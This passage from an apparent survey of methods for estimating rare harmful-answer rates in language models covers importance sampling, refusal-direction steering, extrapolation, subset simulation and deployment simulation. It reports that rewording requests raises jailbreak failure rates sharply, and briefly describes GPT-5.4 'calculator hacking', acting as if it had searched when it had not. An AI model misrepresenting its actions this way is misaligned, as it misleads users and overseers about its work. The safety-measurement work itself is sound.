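A common rule for the number of samples also fails in this case. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that a rare event often requires about e^K samples, where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the proposal is from the ideal one. In the example, e^K is only 224, which is too few. The rule assumes that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, but here half of the target's failures have a tiny weight and half have a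 huge one.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers such cases. For nearly all of the target's failures, the number of samples must be far larger than the failure's probability among the target's failures divided by its probability under the proposal. For the second type, this ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00001, or 50,000, so even 50,000 samples would be too few.

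### Why long answers make the weights unstable

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its weight is too. A small mismatch at each token can therefore become a very large one over a whole answer. *Effective sample size* expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

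Suppose that at each token the target gives two options equal probability, while the proposal gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each token then changes the weight by a factor of only 0.83 or 1.25. The table shows the approximate effective sample size of 1,000 answers as the number of altered tokens grows.

| Altered tokens | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960 |
| 8 | 721 |
| 20 | 442 |
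| 50 | 130 |
| 200 | Under 1 |

*VESPO* (2026), which deals with the same weights in model training, describes their variance as growing exponentially with answer length. The practical remedy is to change as few tokens as possible.

### Building and choosing a proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations or removing one. Stronger steering makes the model fail more often, but it also makes its answers less like the target's. They therefore bring the proposal closer to the target in two ways.

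One is mixing. At each token, the program blends the two models' probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × steered probability + α × target probability

If α is above zero, the proposal can produce anything the target can. Mixing also limits the weights. With α at 0.1, the ratio at any one token can't exceed 10, but over eight tokens the limit is 10⁸. Choosing between the two models once per answer, instead of blending them at each token, would limit the answer's weight to 10, provided the evaluator calculates Q(y) as the same mixture of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer.

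The other is switching, where the altered model writes the first few tokens and the unaltered target writes the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under this procedure as under the target, so their ratios are all 1. In the table above, switching back after eight tokens would give a 200-token answer the same effective sample size as an eight-token answer.

Switching works well for failures that depend on the opening, such as a "Sure" that leads to compliance. It helps little with answers that start with a refusal and turn harmful later. In the toy model, the hidden instructions cut the probability of "Sorry" from 0.70 to 0.05, so any failure that followed a "Sorry" would be sampled 14 times less often than under plain sampling, and each one would carry 14 times the weight.

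The evaluator now has three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*, which looks for the combination closest to the ideal proposal:

1. Draw answers to some of the prompts, picking a random combination of settings for each answer.
2. Judge the answers and calculate the weight of each failure.
3. For every candidate combination, calculate the logarithm of the probability it would have given each failure, multiply by that failure's weight, and add up the results.
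4. Keep the combination with the highest total.

The program can score every candidate on the same answers, so it doesn't need a new batch for each one. Choosing this way also has theoretical support, because Beh and colleagues prove that if a proposal is closer than the target to the ideal in Kullback-Leibler divergence, it fails at least as often as the target.

The method's weakness is that it uses only the failures in the trial batch, so a type of failure that no candidate produces there has no influence on the choice. Angell and colleagues also ran the selection on only a tenth of their prompts and used the winning settings for the rest, so the proposal may work poorly for some prompts.

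### How accurate the estimates were

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five open-weight models from the 10,000-sample experiment. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the chosen proposal and compared the estimate with the failure rate among the 10,000 plain samples. Most of the estimates were close to that rate, and importance sampling came closer to it than plain sampling did with the same number of answers. In a separate check with 500 answers, the selected settings had a lower average squared error on every model than any fixed steering strength.

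Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. This comparison leaves out the extra computing time, since every altered token needs a calculation from both models and choosing the settings requires a trial batch.

The evidence is much better for rates near one in 100 than near one in 10,000. At one in 100, the 10,000 plain samples contain about 100 failures, which gives a good reference rate. At one in 10,000, they contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out every request with no failures among the plain samples, leaving only 56 requests for Olmo-3-7B and 85 for Phi-4. This makes the reference rate too high for the remaining requests where failures are rarest. If a group of requests all had a true rate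 of one in 10,000, those with at least one failure would have an average reference rate of 1.6 in 10,000, and a perfect estimator would appear to underestimate.

A second pair of tests measured sycophancy and *hallucination* (making up facts). Angell and colleagues used 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering them towards the trait instead of away from refusal. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

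These results show that the method works on short exchanges with small models, for failures that steering can bring out. The weights should also work for a model that reasons before answering, if the evaluator includes the probability of the reasoning tokens, but Angell and colleagues did not test this. A long chain of reasoning would make the weights less stable unless the proposal switched back early. The method also needs white-box access.

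### Warning signs

An evaluator can check the weights of the failures after each run. In the worked example, a run might include about 250 failures weighing 0.0002 each and one failure of the second type weighing 10. That one answer then accounts for 99.5% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from about 250 to 1. The evaluator shouldn't report the resulting estimate as a measured rate.

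People should read the failures with the largest weights, because the judge may have flagged one of them by mistake. In the same example, refusals have a weight of about 2, since the target nearly always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. A single refusal wrongly flagged as harmful would add 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimate, which is 40 times the rate of the first type of failure.

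*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a more formal check. The check fits a curve to the largest weights and calculates a number, k̂, that rises as extreme weights become more common. The estimates are unreliable when k̂ is above 0.7. For a failure rate, the evaluator should calculate k̂ twice, once from the weights of all the answers and once from the weights of the failures alone.

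A good diagnostic result is much weaker evidence that an estimate is right than a bad result is that it's wrong. In 99.5% of runs in the worked example, the second type never appears, all the failures have equal weights, and the calculated standard error is 4.5% even though the estimate is half the true rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance calculated from a sample can't be trusted to show when importance sampling has become accurate. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and treating an average below about 1% as a good sign. They also give a counterexample to this test, and the worked example narrowly passes the test, with an average of about 0.9%, even though its estimates are usually wrong.

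Comparing estimates from different proposals makes it harder to miss a whole type of failure. An evaluator could build one proposal by steering the model, another by giving it hidden instructions and a third by retraining it. All three estimates should agree within their sampling error. If one proposal gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and another gives 2 in 10,000, with equally small sampling errors, at least one of them has probably missed some failures. The higher estimate is usually safer to believe, provided it doesn't depend on a few large weights. Even when the estimates agree, all the proposals could be missing the same type of failure.

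Plain samples from the target provide another check, because they include each type of failure in its true proportion. In the worked example, 30,000 plain answers would contain about six failures, including three of the second type. The evaluator could calculate the proposal's probability of writing each failure, and a weight of 10 would show the problem.

### A less successful rerun

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B to compare it with their own method. They used 1,024 answers per run and averaged five runs. The true rates below come from 10,000 plain samples.

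| Topic of the request | Rate from plain sampling | Importance-sampling estimate | Share of proposal answers that failed | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 1.0 |

The averages were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. A single run of 1,024 plain samples would typically have been off by only about 19%, 16% and 62%. An evaluator could have told from the low effective sample sizes that the importance-sampling averages were unreliable.

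The table also suggests a problem with the proposals themselves. For the first two topics, the supposedly unsafe model failed less often than the target. Liu and colleagues may have chosen poor settings, or the selection procedure may not work reliably within such a small budget. Their results therefore show the risk of using the method without checks, but are weak evidence against a well-chosen proposal. Similarly, Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* found importance sampling less efficient than its own method, but describes no mixing or switching in the version tested.

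Another of Liu and colleagues' tests shows that a high effective sample size can be misleading. They estimated how often a very small story-writing model would produce a toxic story. Plain sampling gave a rate of 1.2 in 100,000. In the importance-sampling runs, each with 14,336 answers, 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic and the effective sample size was 747. Yet across 40 runs the estimates had a spread of 3.7 in 100,000, more than twice their average.

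A proposal also depends on the definition of failure used to build it. Liu and colleagues built one to find stories that scored above a strict toxicity cut-off, then reused its answers with lower cut-offs, which counted more stories as toxic. The error rose from 3% at the original cut-off to 58% at the lowest, where the estimate was less than half the true rate. A team that broadens its definition should therefore build a new proposal rather than relabel the old answers, as it could with plain samples.

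### Estimates too small to check

Importance sampling can estimate failure rates far too low to measure by plain sampling. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a failure rate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or one in 200 billion. An evaluator using plain sampling would need about 600 billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion answers by plain sampling. They also note that the smallest non-zero reference rate in Angell and colleagues' tests was one in 10,000.

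Because the weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a lower limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ on the true rate, with 95% confidence, if the judge labelled the failures correctly. The estimate gives no matching upper limit, because the proposal may have missed a much more common type of failure. Even if 10,000 answers sampled directly from the model contained no failures, the upper limit would still be about three in 10,000, roughly a billion times the lower limit.

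Researchers can test an estimator at such low rates if they choose events whose probability they can calculate another way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues did this with events such as a particular token appearing anywhere in an answer. For each plain answer, they added up the model's probability of producing the token at every position before it first appeared. Averaging these sums gives a precise rate even if the token never appears.

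They then retrained the model's weights to make the token more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original, and used the retrained model as the proposal. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this took over 800 times less computation than plain sampling on average, including the training. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Estimates for harmful answers can't be checked this way, because a judge has to read the whole text and the model's token probabilities don't directly give the chance that it will be harmful.

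## Estimating a failure rate in stages

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure in one step, using a proposal model that has to produce every kind of failure often enough. An evaluator can also work in stages, first measuring events common enough to count and then progressing towards the rare one. The evaluator can follow a trend across a series of altered models, or keep the target model unchanged and move through outputs that come closer and closer to failing.

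### The benchmark that started this work

Wu and Hilton (2024) formalized the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a random source of inputs, a model and a yes-or-no property of the model's output, they looked for ways to estimate how likely the output is to have that property when that probability is too small to estimate by plain sampling. Their models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input.

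The researchers tested the methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from lists such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and each method estimated the probability that the model would choose a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

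Two of the four methods used importance sampling over the inputs. The other two did not search for an input that triggers the token. The simpler of these measured how far the token's raw score fell below the highest score on ordinary inputs, fitted a bell curve to the gap, and calculated how often the gap would be zero. It did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), which did better, splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs each first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

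Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, but this ranking depends on how they handled estimates of zero. Importance sampling often estimated zero because it found no triggering input, and their error measure is undefined at zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods without this adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in QLD. In their comparison, QLD had a lower average error than importance sampling on all three models.

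Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer worried about one token could filter it out. Most failures that matter span many tokens.

### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri worked with complete answers to fixed harmful prompts. Their method, *Logit Path Extrapolation*, blends the target with a less safe variant, measures the failure rate of blends that fail often, and extends the trend to the target. At each token, the program combines the two models' raw scores:

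blended score = α × target's score + (1 − α) × variant's score

This is the variant when α is 0 and the target when α is 1. Goodfire's amplification method combines two models' scores similarly, but extrapolates beyond one of the models instead of interpolating between them.

Suppose the blend fails on 10% of answers at α = 0.6 and on 1% at α = 0.8. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −1 and −2. A straight line through them reaches −3 at α = 1.0, which predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for the target.

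The full procedure uses more points:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half are failures.
2. Go back up towards 1, drawing up to 100 answers at each step, and stop at the first step with no failures.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and read off its value at α = 1.

One reason to expect a roughly straight line is that, if a failure depends on one choice between two tokens, blending the raw scores makes the logarithm of the odds change at a constant rate as α rises. Suppose the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are 100 to 1 in the variant and 1 to 10,000 in the target. Halfway between them, the odds are √(100 × 0.0001), or 1 to 10. When failures are rare, the odds almost equal the probability, so the logarithm of the probability also changes at a nearly constant rate. But a real answer involves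 many such choices, and Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an observation, warning that it may not hold in other settings.

The line can bend if blending doesn't change the rate of some failures. In the example, suppose the model also has a second kind of failure, with a rate of 0.5% at every α. The measured rates would be 10.5% and 1.5%. Extrapolating from them would give 0.21% for the target, but its true rate would be 0.6%.

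Small batches add to the error. With only two points, at α = 0.6 and α = 0.8, the prediction is the squared rate at 0.8 divided by the rate at 0.6. A batch of 100 answers at α = 0.8 has about an 18% chance of containing two failures instead of the expected one, which would raise the prediction from 0.1% to 0.4%. More points make the line steadier, but they don't help if the true trend curves beyond the last point.

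### A test of ranking

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model. The less safe variant was the same model with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They started from the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and kept those that produced no failures in 100 answers. They then drew 100,000 plain samples per prompt to separate the prompts that failed at least once from those that never did.

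Each method's AUROC score measures how well its estimates separated the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the failing group gets a higher estimate than one from the other group, with ties counting as half. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling that used the less safe variant as the proposal.

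Like the rank correlations between harmful mass and sampled failures, this score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate. It also doesn't measure whether the method can distinguish a prompt that failed once in 100,000 answers from one that failed 500 times, because both are in the failing group. Chance also affects which group a prompt falls into, since a prompt with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures. The score therefore can't establish Pernice and Aranguri's conclusion that their method recovers the failure rate. They plot predicted and measured rates for some prompts, but a summary of the errors across all prompts would be much stronger evidence.

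The result supports using the method to choose which prompts should get a large plain sample. Pernice and Aranguri also suggest applying it to whole tests, such as checking whether an automated attacker gets any harmful answer over several turns, but they tested it only on single answers.

### Rewriting answers from a random cut

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* changes one answer repeatedly, so that each version depends on the one before. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a form of it from physics and chemistry. The evaluator needs a graded score that rises as an answer gets closer to the rare event. The program then follows these steps:

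1. Draw an ordinary answer and score it.
2. Choose a random point in the answer, delete everything after it and have the model write a new ending.
3. If the new version scores at least as high, keep it. If it scores lower, keep it with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)), and otherwise go back to the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times, recording the current version each time.

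The number b sets how strongly the program favours high scores. When b is 0.5, the program accepts a drop of two points about 37% of the time. For answers of a fixed length, this rule makes the program visit each answer, in the long run, in proportion to the answer's ordinary probability multiplied by e^(b × score). The program can therefore correct for the bias by reweighting, much as in importance sampling.

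A strong bias produces few ordinary answers, so the program raises the bias b in steps. The scores at neighbouring values of b must overlap so that the program can link the rarest answers to unbiased samples through the values in between.

Dorman and colleagues tested this by estimating how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. They used a readability index that rises with characters per word and words per sentence. A score of 14 corresponds to the reading level of a university student. Every story in the main experiment was a 100-token continuation of the same opening about a rhinoceros.

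The researchers compared about four million plain samples with a run of the new method that generated roughly as many tokens. Plain sampling produced few or no stories with extreme scores. The new method could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could, with much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. But when the researchers compared the full runs with runs half as long, some estimates for the rarest scores differed by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. They consider those estimates likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

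The highest-scoring stories were unsophisticated. Many contained one enormous word, such as a name followed by dozens of repetitions of "ru", and the program often got stuck on text like this. A harmfulness score could have the same problem, so people should read the top-scoring answers before trusting the estimate.

### Why harmful answers are harder to reach

Dorman and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work with a plain yes-or-no label. If every refusal scores 0 and every failure scores 1, the scores can't guide the program from refusals towards a failure. The researchers suggest biasing towards a graded score instead, such as the number of words that suggest unsafe text. This score has to rise before the answer becomes a failure, which may not happen if a model switches abruptly from refusing to complying.

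Failures that depend on the first token are especially hard to find this way. Suppose a model can fail only when its answer opens with "Sure", which happens once in 10,000 answers, and each answer is 200 tokens long. Even if the program can cut before the first token, it will do so on only one step in 200. It would therefore try an answer that opens with "Sure" about once in two million steps, whereas plain sampling would produce one about once in 10,000 samples.

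Dorman and colleagues propose writing the new endings with a jailbreak prompt or a specially trained model, which could make such openings much more common. The program would then need token probabilities to correct for the change. The basic version needs only text, but an outsider can use it only if the developer's service lets users supply the start of an answer.

### Multiplying the probabilities of several stages

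*Multilevel splitting* and the closely related *subset simulation* break a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

Four stages with a 10% chance each give a combined probability of one in 10,000. The program scores a random batch and keeps, for example, the top tenth. The lowest score among those becomes the first level. The program then refills the batch with altered copies of those it kept, rejecting any copy that scores below the level, and repeats the process with a higher level.

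Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. A program built each prompt from 40 tokens, using a small model's internal representation of its vocabulary. The open-weight models they tested used greedy decoding, so only the prompts varied. This is one of their results for Qwen3-14B:

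| Stage | Length reached | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 562 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 20,000 tokens | 39.4% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or 0.39%. It took 2,800 answers, and the same number of plain samples would have included about 11 this long, so staging helped only modestly here. It helps more with rarer events, because each extra stage takes 900 answers and reaches events ten times rarer, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million plain samples. They estimate that subset simulation needs roughly 100,000 for the same rate.

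Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the estimate for each of ten stages were 10% too high, the final estimate would be about 2.6 times the true value. The altered copies also resemble the survivors they came from, so a batch of 1,000 provides less information than 1,000 independent samples. If none of the survivors of an early stage lead to a certain kind of failure, the later stages may never produce it.

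Eshra and colleagues' method needs only prompts and answers, so they could also test two commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated a failure rate of 3.4 in 10,000 from 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have found about one failure in that many answers. They checked the method against plain sampling in four configurations, and in each the average of five runs fell within the plain-sampling interval. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

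These rates apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that none of them measures how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Using a different small model to build the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

### A graded score for harm

The length of an answer is easy to grade, but harmfulness isn't. Wang and colleagues take their score from the internal activations of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label unsafe text. A high score doesn't always mean a failure, so they correct the result with labelled examples:

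failure rate = share with a high score × (share of high scorers that are failures ÷ share of failures that score high)

Suppose 2 in 10,000 answers score high, half of those are failures, and 80% of all failures score high. The failure rate is then 0.0002 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 in 10,000.

Wang and colleagues' estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The failures in this test were rare only because the jailbreak success rates, which ranged from 5% to 25%, were multiplied by an assumed share of users who attack the model, such as one in 1,000. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can find a failure that a model seldom produces when attacked. The correction also has to match the kind of attack. For a second kind, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with a new one.

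### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with its random inputs and deterministic output. Instead of altering text, their program alters the activations from which the model calculates its final token scores:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and fit a probability distribution to the resulting activations.
2. Take 2,000 of the activations and score each by the target token's raw score minus the highest score of any other token. Above zero, the model would choose the target token.
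3. Keep the top 40% and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Try 900 small random changes to each copy, using the fitted distribution to keep it plausible and rejecting any change that takes it below the current level.
5. Repeat from the scoring step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

At 40% per stage, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

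Under an error measure that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Under a measure that penalises underestimates more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the safer mistake for an evaluator deciding whether to release a model. Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

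The method estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text. The estimate can also depend heavily on the choice of distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a bell curve, compared with one under the researchers' usual distribution, which allows more extreme values.

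### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Raw token scores from the target and a less safe variant | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line up to the target | Ranking of harmful requests to one small model |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (Dorman and colleagues) | A graded score and a way to continue partial answers | The run is long enough to reach every important kind of answer | Readability of stories by one very small model |
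| Subset simulation over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts, answers and a graded score | Each stage keeps prompts that lead to every kind of failure | Overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts |
| Subset simulation with a judge's activations (Wang and colleagues) | A judge's activations and labelled examples | The correction fits the answers being measured | Jailbreaks made rare by an assumed share of attackers |
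| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's weights | The fitted distribution is accurate for extreme activations | Single tokens chosen after random inputs, in tiny models |

Logit Path Extrapolation comes closest to the usual task of measuring how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Before relying on its predicted rates, an evaluator could test it on prompts where the model fails about once in 1,000 answers. Drawing 100,000 plain samples per prompt would yield about 100 failures, enough to show whether the predictions are typically off by 20% or by a factor of ten. Good agreement at one in 1,000 would still be weak evidence about a prediction of one in a million, because the line must extend much further beyond the measured rates.

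## From one prompt to the risk in use

Even an exact failure rate describes only one prompt. Users word the same request in different ways and ask for many other things, often in long conversations or while the model operates other software. To predict the risk in use, an evaluator has to combine failure rates for many prompts and check that those prompts resemble what users will send.

### Rewording a request

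Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Grok refused to rewrite the other four requests, which concerned biosecurity. They then used importance sampling to estimate each version's failure rate. The table shows two requests picked at random, one about demeaning someone because of their gender and one about spreading prejudice against foreigners.

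| Request | Model | Failure rate of the original | Highest rate among 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Demeaning someone | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Demeaning someone | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Spreading prejudice | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Spreading prejudice | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

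In the first row, the estimate rises 300 million-fold. That factor is very uncertain, because importance sampling gives no useful upper limit on a rate as low as the original's, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. But plain sampling confirms that wording has a large effect. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the highest-rated rewrites. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%.

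These figures compare the original with the worst of 25 rewrites, so they don't measure the effect of a typical rewrite. Some of the increase may also come from changes in meaning. Angell and colleagues consider the rewrites generally equivalent to the originals, but one of their published examples drops an explicit reference to violence.

### Adding up rates across prompts

The expected number of failures is a sum over all the prompts that users send:

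expected failures = sum of (number of times users send the prompt × its failure rate)

Suppose a model receives a million versions of a harmful request each day, with these invented rates:

| Kind of wording | Times sent per day | Failure rate | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 990,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Unusual | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Rare and risky | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

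The total is about 11 failures a day, and 90% of them come from risky wordings that make up one query in 10,000. An evaluator who knew the exact failure rate for a common wording and applied it to all queries would predict one failure every ten days. A random sample of 300 real queries would miss the risky wordings 97% of the time.

For a severe failure, the evaluator may also want to know how likely users are to send a prompt that fails often, since anyone who finds one can reuse it. If a share F of queries has a failure rate at or below some threshold, then for n queries drawn independently,

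chance that at least one query exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9% of queries lie below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 100 queries it is 9.5%.

This is the chance that a risky query arrives, not the chance that the model fails. If the threshold is a 10% failure rate, a query just above it still gets an acceptable answer about nine times in ten. A set of 1,000 queries that each have a 0.1% chance of failure are all far below the threshold, but together they have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

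### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

To use the formula, the evaluator must know how common the riskiest queries are. Measuring the failure rate that only one query in 100,000 exceeds would normally take well over 100,000 test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a much smaller test using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

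They found that the highest failure rate often rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have failure rates of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst query has a rate of 10⁻⁴. Going from the top one in 100 to the top one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a failure rate of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 a rate of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

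The full method converts each query's failure rate p into a score and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b

Because only ten queries determine a and b, chance can change the forecast considerably. In the simplified example, if the worst of the 1,000 queries had a rate of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

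For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

Measuring each failure rate by sampling would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a proxy. For each substance, they wrote one sentence containing harmful information and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes a single run of the model but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In some tests they used only the probability of a key word in the sentence, which assumes that an attacker can write the start of the answer.

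The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A factor of ten is therefore not a safe margin of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

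A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. The researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. However, 100 answers are too few to measure rates much below 1%, and a refusal containing the key word would count as a failure.

### Predicting unseen rewrites

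Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their own estimates of the failure rate. They randomly split their 7,725 rewrites and used 30% to predict the risk from the other 70%. They calculated 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of rewrites in the smaller group at or below each threshold, rather than extrapolating with a fitted line. The predictions closely matched the results for the larger group at several thresholds.

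This test was easier than predicting results for new requests. Angell and colleagues don't mention keeping all the rewrites of a request in the same group. If they split the rewrites individually, there is a 96% chance that every one of the 309 requests had at least one rewrite in the group used for prediction. The test therefore mostly shows that results on known requests can predict results on new wordings of the same requests. A better test would keep all 25 rewrites of each request in the same group. Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, the method also can't forecast a failure rate higher than any in the group it predicts from.

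### Whether test prompts resemble real ones

Both forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Language models wrote the queries in both main tests, so neither test checked the forecasts against what people really ask.

OpenAI has compared how often new models misbehaved in tests before release with how often they did so in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A judge measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and the same judge measured them again in real use after the new model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

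Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models fail. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

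The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

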